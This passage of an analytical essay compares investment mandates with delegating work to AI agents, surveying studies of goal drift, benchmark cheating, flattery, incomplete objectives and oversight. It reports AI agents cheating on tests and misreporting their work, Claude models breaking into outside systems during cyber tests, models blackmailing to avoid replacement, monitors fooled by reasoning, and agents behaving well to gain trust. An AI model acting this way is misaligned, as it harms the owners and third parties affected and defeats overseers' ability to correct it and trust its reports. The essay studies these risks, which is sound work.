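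In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards its main goal of low emissions, and then switch to the main goal and sell its high-emission shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Across the models, failing to sell the old shares caused more drift than buying the wrong new ones. The Japanese firm's portfolio can drift similarly if the firm keeps its shares in a robot maker that has grown large.

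To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the agent's history with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern in their own history, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

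*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters under the original pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had already drifted, and showed it that model's record. Several of the newer models then drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that involved a change of goal.

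In that longer test, many of the models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. Ambiguous instructions were part of the problem. GPT-5 mini did much better when told clearly that its budget included the shares it already held.

Some models also failed to adapt when their goal changed partway through. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

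Fund managers drift for other reasons, such as price changes or gambling to make up a loss. The agents in these experiments had nothing to gain from drifting, and they seem to have drifted because they imitated the record in front of them and responded to persuasive messages. The pension fund could therefore give a replacement model the mandate and the current holdings, but not the old model's conversations. When it amends the mandate, it could start a fresh session and check the first few trades. Neither study tested these precautions or any of the leading models of late 2026. Both also used goals that conflict completely, which makes drift easier to measure than it would be in most real portfolios.

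### Scoring well without doing the work

Some mutual funds make their performance look better by changing the index they compare it with. The AI counterpart is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Researchers call it reward hacking when it arises from the reward used in training.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent agents on work in ten fields and left each agent a way to cheat. One task was part of a contest in which the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The photograph's hidden data pointed to a file containing coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing it did not. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which agents cheated in three of the fields, and the average over all ten.

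| Agent | All ten fields | Mathematical research | Client reports and similar work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
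| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

(The average includes one field, flattery of the user, which the researchers scored on a different scale.)

The researchers measured these rates after planting opportunities to cheat, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Some tasks also made honest success almost impossible. In the jigsaw task, for example, a checker rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only a planted figure. But the agents had no obvious way to know this, and a fund manager whose honest research keeps failing faces a similar temptation to cheat.

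The agents' own reasoning did not always stop them from cheating. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it should not look at the file, and opened it in the next step. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for the rest.

The researchers added a plain one-sentence reminder to the agents' instructions, which helped some agents much more than others. The next table shows the average scores with the reminder.

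| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |

An owner should take such an easy precaution but cannot rely on it. The original instructions mostly left it implied that the agent should work honestly, as an employer would at a job interview. Norway's Supreme Court similarly held DNB to what its investors could legitimately expect.

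Cheating has not risen steadily as models improve. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined how agents passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the test or misrepresented its work. One common way to cheat was to look up the finished solution in the project's version history.

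| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The final drop could be misleading, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which removes that task from the count of passes. To check, Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 had also passed all 36, but it cheated on 67% of them, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. The change in which tasks were counted therefore explains little of the improvement, although differences in how the researchers ran the models may explain some of it.

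The improvement in programming did not carry over to other work. GPT-6 Astra also cheated on none of the software tasks in *CheatBench*, but it cheated on 55% of the client reports and similar tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, likewise found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the highest rate was only 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the lowest was 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An owner that wants to know whether an agent will game an investment mandate has to test it on investment tasks.

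It also has to test again after fixing a weakness. When repairing tasks, Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available by another route, so they ran new attempts on each repaired task and checked how the agents had passed.

A manager who games a benchmark usually gains fees or keeps a client. An agent earns nothing from a better score, but its developer may have trained it by rewarding high scores. The worked mandate drops the performance fee, which removes one reason for a human firm to game the measure but probably wouldn't change a tendency to do so that an agent learned in training.

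### What an objective leaves out

An agent can also do harm without cheating if its objective omits something the principal values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must eventually leave the principal worse off.

In their model, the principal cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot increase them all forever. The agent's objective covers only J of these features, where J is less than L. Whenever an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. If this process converges, every omitted feature therefore ends at its minimum.

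Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. The system maximises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 2 each, the other two at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below zero.

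| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total the system maximises | Total the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's own score rises throughout. The total that the designers care about also rises at first, so anyone who judged the system by its early results would have approved of it, but that total then falls below its starting point.

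The theorem allows for larger losses than this example does. It shows that optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push the principal's welfare below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is normally true when each feature matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do that much harm. In the example, the floor of zero limits the designers' loss to about 3.5 points. The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps optimising until it can't improve its score any further, and an agent that trades for a year under tight limits may never reach that point.

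Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies can work. One is for the agent to leave unchanged every feature that its objective omits, so that any gain in its score also benefits the principal. A ban on borrowing does this for one feature, but the full remedy requires the agent to protect things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the principal can revise the objective regularly. At each review, it gives the agent the features that would add most to its welfare for the resources they use:

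sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the feature, U is the principal's welfare and C measures resource use. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers are right to begin with revenue and engagement. When all four features reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should stop the system. This remedy works only if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the reviews to keep up.

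Investment mandates can fail in the same way, as they did in Kurz and colleagues' simulation when the instructions omitted a client's liability.

These failures have largely the same cause in people and machines. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, since both have to turn what they want into terms they can write down. A human manager may exploit gaps in those terms out of self-interest, but the theorem requires only an incomplete objective and an agent that pursues it thoroughly.

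### Staying close to a safe answer

Direct evidence that AI agents hug benchmarks is thin. The most relevant results come from simulations designed to answer other questions.

In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same set of analysts' scores for up to 50 large US companies and asked each to build a portfolio. The strongest models' holdings overlapped by about 75% to 78% with a simple portfolio that put equal amounts into the top-ranked companies. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, overlapped by only 39% and did worse than the simple portfolio.

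The models probably chose many of the same companies as the simple portfolio because they had the same evidence, not because they were hugging it. They did not see the combined ranking behind it. With the better set of analysts' scores, four of the five models also beat the simple portfolio over two months, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points, which a manager who copied it could not have done. With the weaker scores, none beat it.

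Qu and Chen (2026) found a different mismatch in *CLQT*, where agents often chose portfolios that did not follow from their own analysis of the market. This happened both in simulations of past markets and in four weeks of live trading with pretend money. NBIM looks for the same inconsistency when it compares a manager's holdings with the method the manager describes. The finding is a good reason to check an agent's trades as well as its explanations, but it does not show that the agents were staying close to an index.

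The flattery test in *CheatBench* offers another partial comparison. Phan and colleagues asked agents for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without telling them what the user believed or had invested in. Seven of the nine agents moved between 9% and 16% of the way towards the user's view. An agent that moved 10% of the way would raise an estimate of 40% to about 46% for a user who expected the event to happen. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which moved 35% of the way, would raise it to 61%. A portfolio built on such estimates would lean towards the client's opinions, which may be far from the benchmark.

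Managers hug the benchmark because they can lose a client if they fall behind it. To test whether AI agents respond to the same pressure, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same information, tell only one that the owner will replace it if it trails the index, and compare their active shares. Until researchers run such a test, an owner has little reason to assume that an AI agent will hug its benchmark, but can easily measure whether it does.

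### Breaking limits to finish a task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target, and the instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to access.

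Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, for instance by treating signs of the real internet as part of the simulation, and they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to conceal what they had done. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

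Clearer limits would have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often. But in the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of that incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

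Anthropic is judging its own models, and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. The tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

A fund manager who exceeds a risk limit may be trying to earn a bonus or keep a mandate. The models had neither incentive. Anthropic could not identify a single cause in their training, but it found that additional training in good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

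An owner can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's judgement. In Cai and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a portfolio and a fixed program adjusts it to fit the mandate. If the cap is 5% per company and the model proposes 8% in one, the program cuts the holding. This works only for limits that have been put into the program correctly. When a client describes the mandate in ordinary language, another model translates it into limits. If the description is unclear, the system allows up to 10% in one company, which is too loose for a client who meant to be cautious.

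Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that described the surroundings as simulated. An investment committee that reads only an agent's memo could make the same mistake.

### When the principal invites the misconduct

In the cases so far, the fault lay mainly with the agent, or with whoever wrote its instructions carelessly. But a principal may also want a result without asking how the agent will get it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a set of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

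Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, while claiming a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to a machine. Among those who used a machine, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave it instructions.

| Method | Honest participants |
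|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Giving the machine a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar when participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers attribute the results to people feeling less dishonest when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to report a two as a six, but someone using the dial can ask for profit without saying how to get it.

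This is a direct test of goal-only delegation, but the 15% figure probably overstates the danger in an investment mandate. Lying is the only way to earn more from a die roll, so any request for more profit is a request to lie, whereas an investment manager can raise returns honestly by doing better research. The form of the instructions also matters. By their own account, only about a quarter of participants asked for any cheating when they wrote to the machine in ordinary language, as an owner writing a mandate would. That was roughly the same share as with explicit rules.

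In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. They did so slightly more often in a second task about declaring income for tax. Human and machine agents differed more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though obeying would have earned them more. The language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

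Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the participant's own instructions. But a principal who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add it there. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. Reminders had a large effect in *CheatBench*, but nobody in those tasks had asked the agent to cheat, so that result doesn't show whether reminders work when the principal wants cheating.

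Employees who refuse improper instructions give some protection to an owner that delegates to a human firm. If the owner uses an AI agent instead, it may need to build in a block on such instructions that its own staff cannot switch off, such as a rule enforced by separate software.

In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports instead of writing instructions for it. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A pension fund that picks an AI agent only for its past returns could reward gaming in the same way, even if nobody at the fund intends to.

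## Judging how far the comparison with fund managers holds

AI agents show some of the same failures as fund managers, though often for different reasons. Anyone who treats investment mandates as a precedent for delegating to AI has to decide how much those differences matter. The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Investment mandates are goal-only delegation.
2. Owners have kept adequate control of their money under them.
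3. The written mandate and the owner's oversight gave them that control.
4. Delegating to an AI agent is similar in these respects.

If all four are true, people who supervise AI agents and write careful mandates for them can also expect to keep adequate control. Control is adequate here if the owner can notice a serious departure from the mandate, stop it and survive the loss. An agent under adequate control may still perform badly.

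### How much owners really hand over

A sceptic could object that mandates delegate too little to be a useful precedent. Departures from the benchmark account for only about 3% of the value of Norway's sovereign fund. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, imagined telling an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that this instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may make and which customers it may target.

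But Norway's fund as a whole is a cautious example. Its external managers have real freedom, though they are limited to a list of permitted assets and measured against a benchmark. Even in countries where the fund had two external managers, their combined portfolio overlapped with the benchmark by only 48% on average. The Japanese firm could hold 24 companies out of 1,000. The precedent therefore applies to an AI agent given similar terms, such as the one in the $5 million trial. An instruction like Suleyman's leaves out most of what a mandate contains, so an owner who gives one can't cite the record of owners who wrote mandates as support.

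### Whether owners kept control

Owners and investors have missed serious failures for years. DNB's customers paid for active management they didn't get, and Norges Bank signed a contract that entitled one manager to about 16% of the money under management. Most owners also cannot tell a skilled manager from a lucky one within a reasonable time.

In these cases, though, the harm was limited and somebody eventually stopped it, which counts as control by the modest standard above. Even Unilever's pension fund, which dismissed Mercury for falling far behind the benchmark, had made money over the fifteen months. However, the evidence is biased because it comes mostly from owners that publish their results and from disputes that reached court, and a small fund that quietly overpaid for twenty years would appear in neither.

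*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to enforce the decision. NBIM has both, because it sees every trade and the assets are in Norges Bank's name. A part-time board that gets all its information from an outsourced chief investment officer may have only formal authority.

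Aghion and Tirole also found that close control discourages research. If the pension fund knows enough to overrule the Japanese firm and often does, the firm has less reason to look into ideas that the fund may veto. An AI agent with aims of its own might instead withhold the information people need to overrule it.

### The institutions around the contract

The premise that the mandate and oversight made delegation to fund managers work is weaker, because owners also had a lot of help from law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A person hired for the same job would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because law and custom lead her to expect that she would otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

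The Japanese mandate has gaps like this too. It doesn't forbid the firm to buy shares for its other clients before buying them for the pension fund, but the firm knows it must not. Kolt explains that a fiduciary duty obliges an agent to put the client's interests first, so clients don't have to prohibit every such abuse in writing.

The next table shows which of these supports exist when an AI agent does the work.

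| Support | Human manager | AI system | Its developer | Firm deploying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator can withdraw permission to manage money | None yet | Usually none, if it only supplies the model | Yes, if it gives advice or manages money |
| Fiduciary duty | Must put the client first | None in law | Usually none to the client | Usually, if it gives advice or manages money |
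| Courts | The client can sue | No legal personality | The client may be able to sue, but the contract may exclude liability | The client can sue |
| Reputation | A scandal drives clients away | Nothing to lose | A scandal drives customers away | A scandal drives clients away |
| Own money | Can lose fees and pay damages | Owns nothing | Can lose sales, but rarely shares the client's losses | Can lose fees and pay damages |
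| Rivals | The owner can move the money | The owner can switch models | Competes with other developers | Competes with other firms |

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the same point about courts, which can impose financial and even criminal penalties on human agents who misbehave but not on software. Most of the supports therefore have to act on the people and companies behind the AI agent.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for it. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, and a more general instruction makes the agent's actions harder to foresee. Alternatively, the law could let an agent be sued in its own name, which would require it to have assets for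 a court to seize. They also suggest a form of licensing for agents that work in fields such as finance.

US regulators are still working out who is responsible for AI used in investing. In June 2026, Democrats on a House committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about brokers' duties and developers' accountability when AI agents trade for ordinary customers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026), the SEC has begun asking advisory firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI. These requests put the burden on the firm that deploys the AI. Few firms seem ready for them, since Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that firms use AI more than ever but few have adopted clear policies on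 human oversight.

Securities law has a further gap because fraud cases usually depend on scienter, meaning that someone intended to deceive or knew of the deception. OpenAI's agents recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. Hall asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter if an agent did something similar in the markets and no person was behind it.

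Language models have an advantage over the box-carrying robot because they were trained on a great deal of writing about what people consider right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 that AI systems would need some way to consult outside norms. Today's agents can do that, but one agent in *CheatBench* broke a rule it had just stated. A human carrying the boxes knows the rules and also expects to suffer for breaking them.

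Some of NBIM's control does not depend on these institutions. NBIM can monitor and dismiss a manager without going to court, and an owner can do the same with an AI agent. But no study has separated the effects of monitoring and dismissal from those of the manager's fear of lawsuits and lost clients, so nobody knows how well these measures would work alone.

### What changes when the agent has no career

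An AI agent has no fee or job to protect, so it lacks the Japanese firm's reasons to skimp on research or copy the index. Hadfield and Koh note that people can, at least in principle, design an agent's reward so that it gives the agent no incentive to shirk.

The owner also loses a means of control. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains that economics has two ways to control agents, restricting what can happen and tying payments to results. An investment mandate uses both, through its limits and its fee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that incentive pay doesn't influence an artificial agent, which leaves human review and built-in constraints. These involve a trade-off. If the pension fund raised its approval threshold from $50,000 to $200,000 a week, its employee would review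 far fewer trades, but the agent could put four times as much into a bad company before anyone checked.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes giving a long-lived personal agent something to lose by treating it as an employee, with its own continuation as one of the incentives. The proposal then has to limit the agent's efforts to game the measures used to judge it and to preserve itself. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Oliver's objection seems decisive for an investment mandate. NBIM can dismiss a manager in a day partly because the manager has no way to resist, and an owner should not give an AI agent a reason to look for a way to resist dismissal.

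Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence, while human agents tend to fail through disloyalty. That was a fair description of many AI agents in early 2025, but it fits the deliberate cheating in *CheatBench* less well.

### Testing and watching the agent

An owner can test an AI agent in ways that no fund manager would allow. The owner can also repeat the tests, whereas a human manager would remember the first one and behave differently in the second. If an agent breaks a limit in 1% of tempting situations, an owner who runs 300 such situations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

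These tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside them. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that AI agents would be unable to tell the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. That prediction has proved wrong, as some agents now say they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, by contrast, the models mistook the real internet for a simulation. Owners therefore need to compare test results with the agent's record in actual use.

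An owner can record an AI agent's work in far more detail than a human manager's. NBIM sees a manager's trades but not the thinking behind them. With an AI agent, an owner can keep every instruction, search and order, along with any reasoning the agent writes down. But Rauba and colleagues point to evidence that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, and much of the calculation happens in a form that people cannot yet interpret. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise describes a principal who sees only the traces an agent leaves.

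The same work suggests judging an agent by its losses against its mandate rather than by its success at the task. If the trial agent gained $50,000 by breaking the 4% cap, the pension fund would record a failure. A complete log makes this easy, and the fund would catch a dangerous habit before losing money to it.

### Speed, copies and hidden aims

Records don't help much if nobody reads them in time. Trustees who meet quarterly can cope with a firm that trades a few times a week, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage between meetings. Hadfield and Koh say that trading algorithms probably worsened the 2010 Flash Crash, when about $1 trillion disappeared in 15 minutes. An owner can use a second AI system as a monitor, as Kolt suggests, but the monitor may have faults of its own.

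Copies of an AI agent also share their faults. Suppose an owner has 20 managers, each with a 5% chance of a disastrous mistake in any year. If their mistakes are unrelated, the owner should expect about one a year, and all 20 will almost never fail together. If the owner instead uses 20 copies of one model, and the same news triggers the same mistake in all of them, the average is still one failure a year, but all 20 portfolios fail together about once every 20 years and none fail in the other years. Human managers with the same benchmark also crowd into the same shares, but each uses their own judgment.

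AI agents can create other agents. Under the common law, a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would also bar an agent from passing on more authority than it has, a limit that resembles Norway's rule that the ministry's mandate prevails over the board's. Norway's chain of mandates is a better precedent for a team of AI agents than a single mandate is.

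The hardest difference to deal with is that training may give an AI agent aims that nobody wrote into its instructions. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code. The model then began advising a user with marital problems to hire an assassin, which no one would have predicted from reading the training objective.

NBIM's practice of starting new managers with a small amount works if good behaviour with a little money predicts good behaviour with a lot. It would not catch an agent that behaves well to gain trust and exploits that trust later. Rauba and colleagues class this as adverse selection, in which an agent hides what it is like before the principal relies on it; in moral hazard, the agent hides its actions afterwards. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if people give more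 influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.

A human manager could also behave well until the account is large, but would still face the courts afterwards. It is uncertain whether AI agents behave this way outside experiments. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic assessed its four incidents and found no goal beyond the assigned task. An owner should still limit how much any one agent controls, however good its record.

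### Conditions that finance has and other work lacks

Even a good mandate for a trading agent may be a poor guide to delegating other work to an AI agent, such as scheduling a hospital's patients to shorten waiting times.

| Condition | Pension fund's Japanese mandate | Hospital's scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Daily price | The market values the shares every day | Harm from a late diagnosis may take years to appear |
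| Public benchmark | An index shows what the fund could have earned without the firm | Nobody publishes what another scheduler would have done with the same patients |
| Bounded loss | At most $500 million, without borrowing | Patients may die |
| Quick termination | The fund keeps the shares and can buy an index fund | The hospital may no longer have staff who can do the job |

Without a daily price, people tend to give the agent whatever goal they can measure. Christiano lists pairs of goals that people could confuse this way, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. The hospital could shorten its recorded waiting times by refusing difficult patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a remedy from the economics of pay, rewarding the measurable task less strongly than one could so that the agent does not neglect the rest. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed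 salary instead of a bonus for test scores. The pension fund needs this remedy less because its main goal is money, which is easy to count.

The index also gives the pension fund a fallback. If every Japanese fund manager disappoints, the fund can cheaply buy shares in all 1,000 companies in the index and delegate almost nothing. Few other tasks have a fallback that works without anyone's judgement. Some investments lack one too, as Norway found with office buildings that had neither a quoted price nor a place in the benchmark.

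Losses are limited only while the agent stays within its account. A ban on borrowing protects the pension fund from losing more than it invested, but it doesn't protect anyone else. When Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, they harmed organisations that had delegated nothing to them.

How quickly people can terminate an agent depends on how much they rely on it. Kolt warns that shutting one down may cause heavy losses where the stakes are high. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Christiano imagined a much more extreme case in which people delegate work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could prevent any attempt to go back. Present mandates are nowhere near that, but each department that closes because an agent does its work is a step in that direction, because it makes the right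 to dismiss the agent less useful.

### Whether principal-agent theory applies to AI

Economists and AI researchers have argued since 2019 over whether principal-agent theory can help predict how dangerous AI will be. The debate centers on agency rent, the amount an agent is paid above what the principal would have to pay if it could see everything the agent did. If the Japanese firm would do the work for $2 million a year under perfect supervision, but the pension fund has to offer $3 million to get honest effort, the rent is $1 million a year.

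Christiano described two ways people could lose control of the future. AI systems might pursue easily measured goals until those goals no longer match what people want. Training might also produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training would be a good way to gain it. A chain of failures could then leave those systems in charge. In the first scenario, investors own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money has done some good.

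The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) that this did not fit what economists know about agents. He wrote that the literature had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, yet the rents they earn are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom's wealth, and doubted that the child would do worse with a more capable manager. In his view, people who think AI is radically different have to make the case.

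Many pension trustees are in the child's position, since they know much less than the firms they hire. Their record partly supports Hanson, because small owners pay more and get worse terms but are far from ruined. However, the trustees and the child rely on judges, regulators and rival managers who are about as capable as the agent. If AI agents were more capable than all of those people too, the example would be much weaker evidence for his view.

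Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required very high rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems might earn ordinary rents, become collectively rich and influential, and come into conflict with people later. Principal-agent theory measures how much an agent earns but doesn't cover how the agent later uses those earnings.

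Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing principal-agent models provide little evidence either way. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out a familiar scenario where an AI system takes a catastrophic action that its designers never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that the literature should not be read as showing that such outcomes are impossible. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

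Most models also assume that somebody enforces the contract. Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might be unable to hold advanced AI to a contract. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon notice and stop using the AI. That reply looks optimistic, since DNB's customers stayed for years in funds that were not managed as promised.

One branch of the theory, optimal delegation, leaves out pay and deals with how best to restrict an agent's choices. It is the closest match to a mandate for AI. Carlier and Davidson did not expect it to help, because it assumes that the restrictions hold. That assumption is reasonable for a trading agent whose every order has to pass through separate software, but it may not be for an agent that can break into other computer systems.

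Recent work applies the theory more readily. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists several methods that already rest on it. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it. Kolt expects such an agent to ask for clarification more often, as the pension fund wants its manager to do when the mandate has a gap.

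Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should treat every system in which AI agents delegate as a principal-agent problem. They answer the objection that real agents aren't rational by arguing that the assumption of rationality may suit AI agents better than people, because developers train AI agents to maximise an objective. They also argue that better technology won't remove hidden information, because an owner who could easily check everything would have little reason to delegate.

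The second reply is convincing. The first is less convincing, because an agent can be good at maximising something without anyone knowing what it is. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. The remedies that Rauba and colleagues propose for study include tournaments between agents, which is a strange choice given how leading and trailing mutual funds change their risk late in the year.

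Experiments with AI agents on both sides of a contract give some support to Armstrong's worry. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated workable agreements when little depended on chance, but struggled as uncertainty grew. They rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless told to, and they kept breaking agreements even when the terms became easier to honour. The study suggests that trustworthy contracts between AI agents may require institutions, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued eight years earlier.

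### Whether rivalry forces people to hand over the goal

Some people who worry about AI expect competition to take control away from its users. A company that lets an AI agent act at once will beat one that waits for approval, and a company that lets the agent choose its goals may beat both. Christiano expects countries that slow down to quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Investment mandates are a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, that owners who hand over execution will end up handing over the goal as well. For decades, owners have let managers choose securities while keeping control of the fund's purpose and broad level of risk. But most pension funds cannot lose their members to a rival, so their experience is weak evidence about owners whose survival depends on being fast.

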